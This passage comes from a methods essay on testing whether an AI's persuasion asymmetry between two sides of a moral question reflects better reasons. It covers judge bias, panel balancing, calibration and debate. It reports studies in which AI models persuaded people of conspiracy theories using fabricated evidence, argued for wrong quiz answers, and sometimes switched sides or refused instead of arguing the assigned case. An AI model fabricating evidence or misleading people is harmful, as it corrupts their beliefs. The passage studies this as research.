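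The estimated effects of formatting such as bullet points were almost identical for people and models, although Chen and colleagues describe models as more responsive to it. The effect on people just missed statistical significance, and the model analysis used eight times as many judgements. Length was a strong advantage with both, slightly more so with people. Tests therefore need a length limit whether people or models judge.

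Other results look better for model judges. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, adapted nine published ways of scoring persuasion and ran them on the same 15 models. In one method, a judge picks the more convincing of two written rationales. On 211 such comparisons that people had also made, their main judge, GPT-4o, agreed with people 77% of the time (kappa 0.62). An older judge had a kappa of 0.46. Models seem to be much better at predicting which text people will call convincing than at predicting whose mind will change, although the two studies used different texts and models.

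The nine methods ranked the models' persuasiveness differently, and seven models came first on at least one method. Among the eight methods that gave reliable scores, the average rank correlation was 0.25, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Among the five strongest models, it was 0.00. The type of task seemed to matter more than how a method scored persuasion, and some of the differences in ranking came from models refusing manipulative tasks.

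Replacing the judge made less difference. A second judge ranked the models almost the same way on two of the three methods that use a judge, with correlations of at least 0.97, and fairly similarly on the third (0.73). The simulated listener could matter more. One method scores how well a model persuades a simulated person to eat less meat, and two versions of that person, with different personas, gave rankings with a correlation of −0.30. Each version took part in only 40 conversations per model, so some of this disagreement is noise.

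Two judges can agree about which AI persuades best even if one or both of them favour one side of a question. If a judge gives every case for "permissible" an extra 10 points, and each AI argues both sides equally often, the ranking of the AIs stays the same. A both-sides test would report the 10 points as an asymmetry.

### Correcting for the judge's own view

The first step is to record each judge's view of the exact claim before they read either case. *Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) recorded people's prior beliefs and personality before showing them arguments, then used both to predict how far their beliefs would change. People can answer some days in advance, as in a test of attitude change, and a model should answer in a separate conversation. Wang and Koch found that models generally give more weight to a view presented as their own earlier answer, so leaving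 a model's first answer in the conversation could strengthen the bias researchers want to measure.

Researchers who know the judges' views can balance the panel. With equal numbers from each camp, the 71% in the first example becomes 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 50%, which is correct. If 80% of an existing panel is on one side, researchers can instead give each camp half of the total weight. The result is then about as precise as one from a balanced panel with 64% as many judges.

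A statistical model can do the same job and also estimate how strongly judges favour their own side:

log-odds of a verdict for the claim = q + d × s

Here *s* is 1 for judges who already accepted the claim and −1 for those who rejected it, *d* is the effect of the judge's own view, and *q* is the pro case's advantage with a judge who has no view. In the first example, 85% of judges who accept the claim vote for it, as do 15% of those who reject it. The log-odds are 1.73 and −1.73, so *d* is 1.73 and *q* is 0, which correctly indicates no difference between the cases.

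But it assumes that both camps are equally loyal. Suppose people who think eating these animals is wrong choose their own side 95% of the time, and people who think it permissible do so only 75% of the time. The log-odds are now 2.94 and −1.10, and their average, q, is 0.92. A judge with no view would supposedly vote for the claim 72% of the time. That may be true, or the first group may have organised their lives around their view and be unwilling to give it up. The verdicts on this one question would be the same in both cases.

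A judge's verdicts on other questions can help separate their loyalty to their own side from the strength of each case. *Item response theory*, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate from the same answers, offers a way to estimate both. It needs several verdicts from every judge. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* concentrated on debate.org voters who had responded to at least ten debates. The model can allow for a judge who sticks to their own view on every subject, but not for one who is stubborn only about one subject, such as meat.

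Researchers could instead count only verdicts that go against a judge's first view, since loyalty to that view can't explain them. They would need to compare rates rather than totals. In the first example, 12 of the 80 judges who first answered "permissible" would switch to "wrong", and 3 of the 20 who first answered "wrong" would switch to "permissible", so the rate is 15% in both groups. Even these rates are very sensitive to mistakes in the first answer.

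Suppose nobody changes their mind, but 5% of judges misread the question at the start and record the opposite of their view. Of 100 judges, 80 think eating these animals is permissible and 20 think it is wrong. Four of the 80 record "wrong" by mistake, and 1 of the 20 records "permissible". The recorded "wrong" group then has 23 members, and the 4 misplaced ones later vote "permissible", an apparent conversion rate of 17%. The recorded "permissible" group has 77 members and 1 apparent convert, a rate of about 1%. The popular side seems to have won easily. Errors of this kind may partly explain why popular sides did so well by conversion rate in the public debates described earlier. Asking for the first view twice and dropping judges who contradict themselves removes most of these errors.

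A seemingly more direct solution is to ask judges which answer is right and then which side argued better, but a similar separation removed very little of the bias among Lord and colleagues' students. The students rated how well each study had been done as well as how convincing it was. Supporters of the death penalty preferred the study on their side by 3.1 points for quality and 3.2 for convincingness, and opponents by 1.8 and 2.2. The separate question is still worth asking, because a judge who says "the other side argued better, but I haven't changed my mind" gives information that a single verdict would hide.

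Weighting verdicts by confidence is less promising. Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25. The judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after hearing one advocate, and they were most overconfident when they claimed to be more than 80% sure. In a both-sides test, giving confident judges more weight would probably favour those most committed to one side.

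The decisive check on a model judge is to compare its verdicts with changes in human attitudes. Researchers can run the full test with people on perhaps a third of the questions, then see whether the model's verdicts show the same asymmetry as the human results on each one. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a judge can be right about most arguments and still lean towards one side. If the model fails the check, its verdicts may still be useful for finding refusals or counting factual claims, but not for estimating the asymmetry.

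### Why a balanced panel is not a neutral one

Having equal numbers of judges on each side removes the advantage of having more supporters, but the two halves of the panel may not be equally open to argument. In the 1979 experiment, an evenly split panel would still have preferred the study that found deterrence by 0.5 points, because supporters of the death penalty favoured their own side more strongly than opponents did. With 24 students in each group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, but a similar gap in a larger panel might not be.

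Balancing a panel between the two sides distorts the results when nearly everyone agrees on the question. Suppose 2% of people think it acceptable to take a short cut in a marathon. Researchers would have to screen about 2,500 people to find 50 who think so and fill half of a 100-person panel. Those 50 might be contrarians, careless readers or people with an unusual idea of what a marathon is for, yet they would have as many votes as the panellists representing the other 98%.

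Balancing a panel of judges on one claim can cancel out their disagreement about it, but it doesn't correct mistakes they share in their other beliefs. For example, half of the judges could think eating well-treated animals is wrong and half think it permissible, while nearly all of them assume that an animal has no interest in its own future. An argument that depends on such an interest would do badly with both halves.

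Panels of AI models are especially likely to share mistakes. Chen and colleagues found that their eight models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. If ten judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6, their average is about as informative as 1.6 independent judges (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6)). Letting the models discuss the cases first could make this worse. Wang and Koch found that even the more capable models, which resisted a majority, gave way when every other participant disagreed with them.

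Giving models different personas doesn't reliably produce different judges either. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a particular participant would, and supplied the person's demographic details and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, its verdicts matched that person's 66% of the time, compared with 68% when it had no persona and 50% expected by chance. The persona helped after consultancies, raising agreement from 52% to 65%.

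Publishing the results for each camp is therefore better than publishing a single balanced average, because readers can then calculate the outcome for any panel they consider fair, as in the table of death-penalty ratings. Suppose 30% of judges who accept the claim about meat vote for the case against it, and 10% of those who reject the claim vote for the case in its favour. The case against would win with any panel in which fewer than two-thirds of judges initially accepted the claim. Readers who suspect that one camp is more stubborn can also work out how large the difference would have to be to explain the result.

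## What both-sides tests show when the right answer is known

Equal effort, equal room to move and a balanced panel remove the ordinary biases from a both-sides test, but the test may still fail to detect that one side has better reasons. Researchers can check this by *calibrating* the test, which means first running it on factual questions whose answers they know. If the AI moves people further when arguing for true claims than for false ones, the test has detected a *truth advantage*. If there is no such difference, an asymmetry of zero on a moral question may mean only that the test is insensitive.

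A calibration is most useful when it closely matches the moral test, with the same AI, similar participants and conversations of the same length. Experiments on conspiracy theories, quiz questions and reading tests show that the correct side isn't necessarily more persuasive.

### Equal averages on conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. These include the work described earlier, in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. An AI fact-checker classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so the side arguing against a theory was nearly always right.

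The first study used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. In the second study, the standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. The gap between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either study. Across the two studies, the gap averages about 0.3 points, with a 90% interval from roughly −1.2 to 1.9, well inside the 3-point equivalence margin used earlier.

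But the design could have hidden a truth advantage. Nearly everyone rated a sentence that asserted the theory, so arguing for the true side almost always meant arguing against the sentence. The 2-point agreement bias in the earlier example would make a truth advantage of 4 points look like zero. The researchers also had no control arm, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else. Even 1 point of drift towards belief would hide another 2 points of the advantage. A calibration set with equal numbers of true and false claims would largely cancel both errors.

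The averages also hid a difference in the size of individual shifts. In the first study, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Small shifts were more common when the AI argued for the theory. Two arms can differ like this and still have the same average. For example, the average is 12 points if everyone moves 12 points, and also if a quarter of people move 48 points and the rest don't move.

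Costello and colleagues suggest that truth may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, and they found the same pattern in their fourth study. Starting ratings may explain part of the pattern. Only people who start at 60 or below can rise by 40 points, and only people who start at 40 or above can fall by 40. Starting ratings averaged about 55, so more people could probably make a large fall than a large rise. A both-sides test should report the share of large changes as well as the average, but it should count large changes only among people who start between 40 and 60, because they can move 40 points either way.

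### How an accuracy rule creates an asymmetry

In the third study, the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it argued. The case for the theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while the case against it still lowered belief by 11.0, so the instruction produced a gap of 6.4 points between the two sides.

About half of this asymmetry came from unequal compliance. The AI argued against the theory in 99.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to, but argued for it in only 85.2%. In the remaining conversations on that side, it often ended up debunking the theory while laying out the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the researchers compared only conversations in which the AI would have complied on either side, the asymmetry shrank to 3.1 points, which was just significant (p = 0.045).

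The other half probably reflects how much the case for a conspiracy theory depends on false claims. Without the rule, 23% of the standard model's factual claims for the theory were false, compared with 4.5% of its claims against. With the rule, the shares were 5.9% and 4.0%. The AI could still mislead people with almost entirely true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

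The fourth study used newer models with their normal safeguards and again allowed them to invent evidence. The next table shows three of these models.

| Model | Complied when told to argue for the theory | Effect arguing for | Effect arguing against | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

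A researcher who used only Claude would have reported an advantage for false claims, and one who used only Gemini would have reported an advantage for true ones. The margins of error are about 5 to 8 points, so some of this variation is chance, but calibrating with one model can't substitute for calibrating with another.

When told to argue for the theory, the fourth model, GPT-5.2, did so in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Belief fell by 14.0 points in the group that was supposed to hear the case for the theory. This is a good result for public safety, but it happened because the model usually didn't argue for the false theory. Someone who looked only at the change in belief could mistake it for evidence that people recognise the truth when they hear both cases.

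Accuracy rules are still reasonable in a both-sides test, as long as researchers use the same rules in the calibration. If they give the AI a fact sheet for the moral questions, they should give it one for the factual questions too. If only the calibration uses a rule, the truth advantage found there might depend on that rule, and researchers might wrongly expect the moral test to be as sensitive without it.

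### What people post and how they respond to corrections

In the fourth study, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. Nobody published the posts. Five AI models scored each post's stance without being told which case its author had heard.

After the AI argued against the theory, the share of people likely to post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2. When the AI argued for the theory, the share likely to post in favour rose by 4 to 9 points with Claude, Gemini and Grok, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, that share fell by 20.8 points. In conversations where the AI complied, arguing against the theory shifted what people were likely to post about three times as much as arguing for it.

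This gap can't come from belief alone, because it was just as large among people whose belief had not moved towards the AI's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about sharing things that may be false, partly to protect their reputations. On a moral question, the same caution would favour whichever answer is more respectable. A person who has come to doubt that eating meat is acceptable may keep quiet among farmers and speak up among vegetarians, so if people posted more in support of one side, that would be weak evidence that its argument was better.

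The researchers also tested whether a correction could undo the harm. In the first study, people who had heard the case for their theory then talked to a second AI, which rebutted the false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the fourth study, people who had heard the case against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their new view.

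Participants in the first study had already read a notice that the AI might have used fabricated information. The second AI also received the first one's instructions and had to correct errors, a much easier task than arguing the opposite side. The result therefore may not show that truth has an advantage once people hear a reply. A fair test would give participants no warning and use the same instructions for both replies.

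### A quiz with paid persuaders

Quiz questions make calibration simpler because researchers can check each answer against a key. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a ten-question quiz for money. Some worked alone, and others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus for steering quiz takers to the assigned answer.

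People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was right and 45.7% when it was wrong. The figures for human persuaders were 85.1% and 35.4%. These gaps overstate how much being right helped the persuaders, because people working alone already got 70.2% of the questions right. Someone who ignored Claude would still have chosen its answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong.

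Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for the wrong one, compared with people working alone. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction. Subtracting Claude's loss from its gain turns its apparent 43-point advantage into a 2.9-point disadvantage, with a margin of error of probably around 7 points.

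Again, the answer depends on the scale, because accuracy could rise by only 30 points but fall by 70. The next table uses Claude's group averages.

| Scale | Towards the right answer | Towards the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12.2 | 15.1 |
| Share of the remaining distance | 41% | 22% |
| Log-odds | 0.69 | 0.65 |

False answers did slightly better in points, true answers did much better by share of the remaining distance, and the two were nearly equal in log-odds. Researchers who plan to report a moral test on all three scales should also calibrate it on all three.

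The quiz also shows why each person's first conversation matters most. Compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Liu and colleagues found that people trusted Claude less after confidently rejecting one of its false claims. By the tenth question, the gap in compliance between true and false claims therefore reflected what people had already concluded about Claude as well as the current argument.

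### Resistance from people who already know

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines when a truth advantage appears. In four experiments, participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%, then discussed five of the questions with an advisor who argued for the right or the wrong answer. The advisor was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

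The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had been very unsure about, and the AI always disagreed with the participant. In the first experiment, the AI persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, which is not a significant difference. The second also found that the AI was no more persuasive on these questions when it was right.

The researchers then combined the 677 AI conversations from all four experiments in which the AI's past accuracy couldn't explain the result. They estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point among people who were 50% confident and 17 points among people who were 90% confident. The next table shows the source of this advantage.

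| The participant's first answer | AI's success at 50% confidence | AI's success at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right, so the AI argued for the wrong answer | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong, so the AI argued for the right answer | 83% | 77% |

Almost the whole advantage came from people who were already confident of the right answer and hard to talk out of it. People who were confident of a wrong answer gave it up much more readily, so confidence alone doesn't explain the result. Presumably the people who were right knew something that the false argument contradicted. This analysis was exploratory. In the planned test in the fourth experiment, which used questions people were confident about, human persuaders did clearly better when they argued for the right answer (65% success) than for a wrong one (33%). For GPT-5 the figures were 78% and 63%, and the difference narrowly missed significance.

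This result makes it harder to decide whom to recruit. People who rate a claim 50 have equal room to move in either direction, but they have no confidence in either answer, and Jones and colleagues found no truth advantage among such people. The conspiracy experiments also recruited unsure people, which may be one reason their averages came out even. Researchers should therefore also calibrate with confident people on both sides, comparing people who start at 5 and hear the case for the claim with people who start at 95 and hear the case against. Both groups have 95 points of room to move, but matching people this way has the drawbacks described earlier, so this comparison should supplement the one among people near 50.

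The discussion itself also seems to matter. In the third experiment, some people got only a one-line message naming an answer. When participants received no feedback on their answers, the AI succeeded in 81% of conversations when arguing for true answers and 48% when arguing for false ones, but the one-line messages worked no better for true answers (25%) than for false ones (32%). This fits the idea that false positions do worse when people can question them.

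The AI conceded in 8.0% of conversations where it argued for a false answer, and in only one of the 1,467 where it argued for a true one. Nearly half of the concessions involved a question about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day, where the AI had to argue that the starter reached half its day-10 size on day 5 (the correct answer is day 9). An honest advocate might well concede too, so excluding these conversations could remove part of the truth advantage. When Jones and colleagues excluded them, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance. They treat the reduced figure as a lower bound. A both-sides test should report the asymmetry with and without concessions.

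Their AI results are also limited because the true answer was the one the AI would normally give. If models argue better for their default views, some of the truth advantage could come from that. The human results offer some reassurance, since persuaders who argued for the truth succeeded about equally often whether they had first got the question wrong (57%) or right (55%). With an AI, researchers can separate the two effects by including questions it consistently gets wrong. In the earlier notation, its truth advantage is *v* + *h* on questions it normally gets right and *v* − *h* on questions it normally gets wrong, so averaging the two gives *v*, the advantage of truth itself.

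### Truth in debates

The best-known evidence that the correct side wins arguments between AI models comes from debates. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), models argued about science-fiction stories that the judges couldn't see. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after consultancy with a single AI, and 60% with no help. For model judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

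The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating many arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to succeed. In debates, this increased the advantage of arguing for the right answer. In consultancy, it helped the wrong answer more than the right one, and judges became less accurate. The simplest both-sides test is a pair of consultancies, so it uses this second format.

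The debaters in that study could also quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues note that without this check, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a story that supported it. The models they used are now old, and later experiments have been less encouraging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, review this work and report that when debaters have no text hidden from the judge, debate doesn't consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four methods of supervising AI, in which debate did best but every method worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

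Carro and colleagues ran their own debates on little-known scientific and technical subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 on both sides and no hidden text. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among human judges who heard a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who heard a single AI. Part of the rise may be regression to the mean. The debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised their accuracy by about 9 of the 16 points. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall was not statistically significant.

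If researchers calibrate the test and find a truth advantage in debates but not in separate conversations, they should run the moral questions as debates too, or at least have each group hear a reply.

### How much a null result shows

These experiments suggest that a both-sides test will often fail to identify the true answer to a factual question. Suppose researchers think there is a 50% chance that the better answer to a moral question has a persuasive advantage. Suppose also that the test reports an asymmetry 5% of the time when there is no advantage. The next table shows how the test result should change their estimate, assuming the test is as sensitive to good moral reasons as it is to factual truth.

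| How often the test detects truth on factual questions | Chance of an advantage after a null result | Chance of an advantage after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 60% | 30% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 95% |

If the test detects truth only 30% of the time, a null result lowers the estimate from 50% to 42%, which hardly justifies running the experiment. If it detects truth 90% of the time, the same result is strong evidence that neither side has an advantage.

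The right-hand column depends heavily on the 5% figure. Researchers can check that figure with questions where neither side has better reasons, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even. If the test shows an asymmetry on 20% of these questions, a positive result from the test in the first row raises the estimate only to 60%.

Detecting which side is true on a single question takes very large samples, so estimating the average advantage of truth across questions may be more practical. If true claims beat false ones by 1 point on average, and the moral test can't detect asymmetries smaller than 3 points, researchers should expect a null result even if good moral reasons work as well as true factual claims.

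### Questions with nothing to look up

Some of these lessons apply directly to moral questions. Unequal compliance, drift, agreement bias and unequal room to move distort results in the same way whatever the subject. Researchers can report large changes as well as averages for any claim.

Accuracy rules work less well for moral questions. A fact-checker can assess whether pigs form plans, but not whether killing a creature with plans wrongs it. If researchers tell the AI to make only accurate arguments, it may take this to mean it should argue only for the moral view it accepts, as GPT-4o sometimes switched sides in the third conspiracy study. Telling it to keep to a shared fact sheet avoids that problem.

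Researchers also can't use the pattern that Jones and colleagues found for moral questions. Jones and colleagues knew the right answers, so they could show that people who were confidently right resisted persuasion more than people who were confidently wrong. If confident meat-eaters resist more than confident vegetarians, the reason could be that the meat-eaters are right, that they have more to lose, or that most of their friends agree with them. Jones and colleagues say it isn't clear how well their results would generalise to politics and ethics, where people's views may be part of their identity.

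The choice of factual questions can narrow the gap. The truth about a conspiracy theory usually depends on evidence that people can't check during a conversation, but they can work through the sourdough puzzle in their heads. Moral arguments are more like the puzzle, since people can test a principle against other cases without looking anything up. Logic and probability puzzles are therefore better than conspiracy theories for calibrating a test, and should be used alongside the near-consensus moral questions recommended earlier. If a test can't detect the truth even when people could check every step themselves, there is little reason to expect it to detect the better side of a moral dispute.

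## Whether a persuasion asymmetry is evidence of moral insight

Suppose researchers run the test about meat with every control described so far, and the case for "wrong" still moves people 5 points further than the case for "permissible". Jones and Bergen (2024) consider a similar result in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on AI persuasion. If judges who read AI debates about eating animal products tend to settle on one side, that side may have the stronger position, or the models may have picked up a bias in training. The audience may also be biased.

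### The inference step by step

The argument from a persuasion asymmetry to better moral reasons has five premises:

1. The AI argued equally hard and equally well for both sides.
2. People had equal room to move in both directions.
3. The audience and judges were not partial to either side.
4. Under these conditions, the side with better moral reasons persuades more, and two sides with equally good reasons persuade equally.
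5. The case for the claim persuaded more.

If all five are true, the claim has the better reasons, because the other side would have persuaded more if its reasons had been better, and the test would have been a tie if they had been equally good.

The second half of premise 4 is easy to overlook. Even if good reasons always help a case, one side's lead doesn't show that good reasons produced it if something else could have done so.

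Even a sound version of this argument gives evidence about the claim, not about the AI's moral insight, because an AI can write two good cases and leave the audience to choose without having any insight of its own. To test for insight, researchers could ask the AI beforehand which answer is right, then see how often it picks the side that later persuades more. With 60 questions, an AI that guessed would pick that side about 30 times, and would have a less than 1% chance of picking it 40 or more times.

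A high score would still have two possible explanations besides moral insight. The AI may argue better for its default view, which researchers can check with a second advocate. It may also just be good at predicting what people will accept. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) argues by analogy that perfectly predicting people's answers to arithmetic questions wouldn't make a system good at mathematics, because it would repeat their mistakes, such as thinking that division always makes a number smaller.

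### How much one result should change a view

The premises will never be exactly true, so a more useful question is how strongly a result supports the claim. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the claim has better reasons, divided by the probability of the same result if the claim doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose a claim with better reasons produces a clear lead in 40% of tests, and a claim without better reasons produces the same lead in 25% of tests because the audience shares a bias towards it. A clear lead is then 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 times as likely if the claim has better reasons. After seeing one, someone who gave the claim a 50% chance of having better reasons should move to 62%, and someone who started at 20% should move to 29%.

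Recruiting more people wouldn't remove the shared bias, and the calibration in the last section wouldn't reveal it. People have no moral feelings about whether the number of stars is odd or even, so a test can show no asymmetry on that question and still be biased on questions about animals.

Reducing the test's bias can strengthen the evidence more than increasing its sensitivity. If the claim's better reasons produced a lead every time, the likelihood ratio would rise only to 4 (1 / 0.25). If researchers instead cut the rate of false leads from 25% to 5%, the ratio would be 8, and a person who started at 50% could move to 89%.

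### Do better moral reasons persuade more?

Jones and Bergen give several reasons to expect truth to have an advantage in argument. A true account is consistent with itself and with what people observe, while someone defending a false one may have to hide contradictions. Human reasoning may have evolved partly to catch misleading claims. Combining many people's opinions can cancel out individual errors.

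Some of this carries over to ethics. An AI arguing that a painless death never wrongs an animal has to explain why a painless death would wrong a person, and listeners can notice if the explanation contradicts something the AI said earlier. But consistency is a weak test, because two opposed moral theories can both be consistent. Ethics also has no agreed equivalent of an observation. The closest is a firm intuition about a particular case, and a biased audience may have biased intuitions.

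Combining opinions helps only if people are more often right than wrong. If 101 people each independently have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each person's chance is 45%, that falls to about 16%. So when a shared bias pushes each person's chance slightly below 50%, a larger audience makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

There are also reasons to expect the correct side to have no advantage. As Jones and Bergen point out, a misleading argument can take whatever form suits the listener, while an honest one has to fit the facts. Their example is young-earth creationism, which may stay popular because it is easier to picture than evolution, gives people a sense of purpose, and is hard to give up in communities where most people believe it. The view that eating meat is permissible could benefit in the same ways, whether or not it is correct.

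Truth had a clear advantage in some experiments on factual questions and none in others, so premise 4 is still a hypothesis that may hold for some audiences and questions. Each of the main objections to it suggests a further test.

### Biases the whole audience shares

The members of a balanced panel can still share a bias. If they all care more about animals with expressive faces, an argument about pigs will persuade them more than an equally good one about fish. The asymmetry would look like evidence of moral insight, but the panel's shared bias would have caused it.

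The best response is to repeat the test in societies with different moral traditions. Suppose the claim leads in all three societies tested. If the results are independent, the probability of this is 0.4³, or 6.4%, when the claim has better reasons, and 0.25³, or 1.6%, when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio rises from 1.6 to about 4.1. If all three societies share the same bias, the ratio stays at 1.6 because the second and third tests add no new evidence.

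Researchers should therefore choose societies whose relevant assumptions differ widely. For the claim about meat, a society with a long vegetarian tradition and one that depends on herding would be more informative than two European countries. Researchers would also need local writers to check the arguments. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models and found that the papers took almost all their theoretical frameworks from Western philosophy and psychology.

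Some biases may be common to all human societies, such as a preference for one's own relatives or species, and comparing cultures can't expose these. In a dispute about eating animals, for example, every possible audience is human and has an interest in the answer, and the animals can't vote to offset that interest.

### Arguments with more practice behind them

One side may also have better arguments because more people have worked on them. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, describes a "marketplace of arguments" in which individuals and institutions supply the arguments that everyone else uses. Ideally, this marketplace would offer a representative sample of the arguments on each side. But a view with wealthy or numerous supporters may have defences refined over centuries, and an AI trained on these defences can reproduce them.

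Familiarity can also count against a case, as noted earlier, so the head start may be partly hidden.

One check is to have the AI write more drafts of both cases and pick the best of each. If the lead shrinks from 6 points with one draft to 3 with the best of ten and 1 with the best of a hundred, the winning side probably started with better-developed arguments, and the extra drafts helped the other side catch up. A lead that stays at 6 is harder to explain this way, though a hundred drafts can't improve a case as much as centuries of criticism can.

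Researchers can also test the same principle on an unfamiliar question, such as whether it is wrong to kill members of an imaginary species that makes plans for the future but can't suffer. People have no food traditions to defend here, and neither side has a stock of old arguments. If the case for "wrong" is more persuasive than the case against it for real animals but not for the imaginary ones, its advantage probably came from something other than the principle about plans.

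### Correct views that sound wrong

Some correct moral views may be hard to believe at first. For example, if strangers on another continent matter as much as neighbours, most people are doing much less for them than they should. An audience may reject such a view because it is demanding or strange, even if the reasons for it are good.

If most correct views are unintuitive, a clear lead in persuasion could be evidence against a claim. Suppose a claim with better reasons gets a clear lead in only 15% of tests, while other claims get one in 25%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, so a lead should lower someone's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 38%.

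Researchers can reduce this problem by recording in advance which side intuition and self-interest favour. A win for the other side is then stronger evidence that it has better reasons. Suppose the test is about eating meat, which few people want to give up. If "wrong" wins 20% of tests when it has better reasons and 5% when it doesn't, a win is four times as likely when it has better reasons. If "permissible" wins 60% of tests when it has better reasons and 45% when it doesn't, a win is only about 1.3 times as likely.

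It isn't always clear which way the bias runs. People who enjoy meat may also want to seem kind to animals when a researcher is asking. Anonymous answers would help, and so would asking people how much money they would want for giving up meat for a month.

People may also come to accept an unintuitive view if they have more time. Jones and Bergen describe a proposal for checking an AI's statements by asking whether the listener would change their mind after researching the topic for a day. In a both-sides test, people could spend that day researching and then rate the cases again. Ideally, they would reach what philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*, where further thought would no longer change their judgement. If a case starts behind and gains steadily as people reflect, there may be good reasons for it that people miss when they rate it quickly.

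But people can also use the time to find excuses. Someone who feels uneasy about eating meat after the conversation may spend the day looking for reasons to continue. Researchers could ask people to write down the best argument they found for each side, which would show whether they had looked at both.

Hearing a reply from the other side is a better check than time alone. McKenna quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Mill thought that people who couldn't answer the opposing case should suspend judgement. McKenna considers this a demanding rule for individuals, but Mill's point is a serious problem for the simplest both-sides test, where everyone gives a rating after hearing only one case.

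### If there are no moral facts

*Moral realists* think that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone believes, and *anti-realists* deny this. If anti-realists are right, a persuasive case can't be tracking moral facts, so a persuasion asymmetry may seem to be only a fact about psychology.

Many anti-realists still distinguish better reasons from worse ones. A person's moral view may depend on a false belief about how animals live, or conflict with something else the person cares about more. An argument that reveals either problem gives them a good reason to change their view, even if no moral fact is involved. If one side stays more persuasive after reflection and rebuttal, that is evidence of what people would accept if they were thinking well. Some anti-realists hold that a moral view is right only in the sense that people would accept it under those conditions.

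Realists and anti-realists can interpret the same results differently. If, after long reflection, one society is persuaded that an act is wrong and another that it is permissible, a realist will conclude that at least one of them is mistaken. An anti-realist may conclude that each has reached the right answer for itself. If every society agrees, an anti-realist needs little further evidence, but a realist can still wonder whether they are all wrong.

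It is also possible that neither side has better reasons. Suppose someone gives this a 50% chance and gives each side a 25% chance of having better reasons. As before, the claim gets a clear lead 40% of the time if it has better reasons. Suppose it also gets a clear lead 25% of the time if neither side has better reasons, and 10% of the time if the other side has them.

| Possibility | Before the test | After a lead for the claim |
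|---|---|---|
| The claim has better reasons | 25% | 40% |
| Neither side has better reasons | 50% | 50% |
| The other side has better reasons | 25% | 10% |

The result is useful evidence about which side is more likely to be right, assuming one of them is. With these numbers, it provides no evidence about whether one side is better.

### Leads that grow with knowledge

If one side has better reasons, its lead should usually grow as people become better able to judge the arguments. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to study the subject for two hours, two days or not at all before the persuasion test. The reading should include good work on both sides. The next table shows the asymmetries, in points, that different causes might produce.

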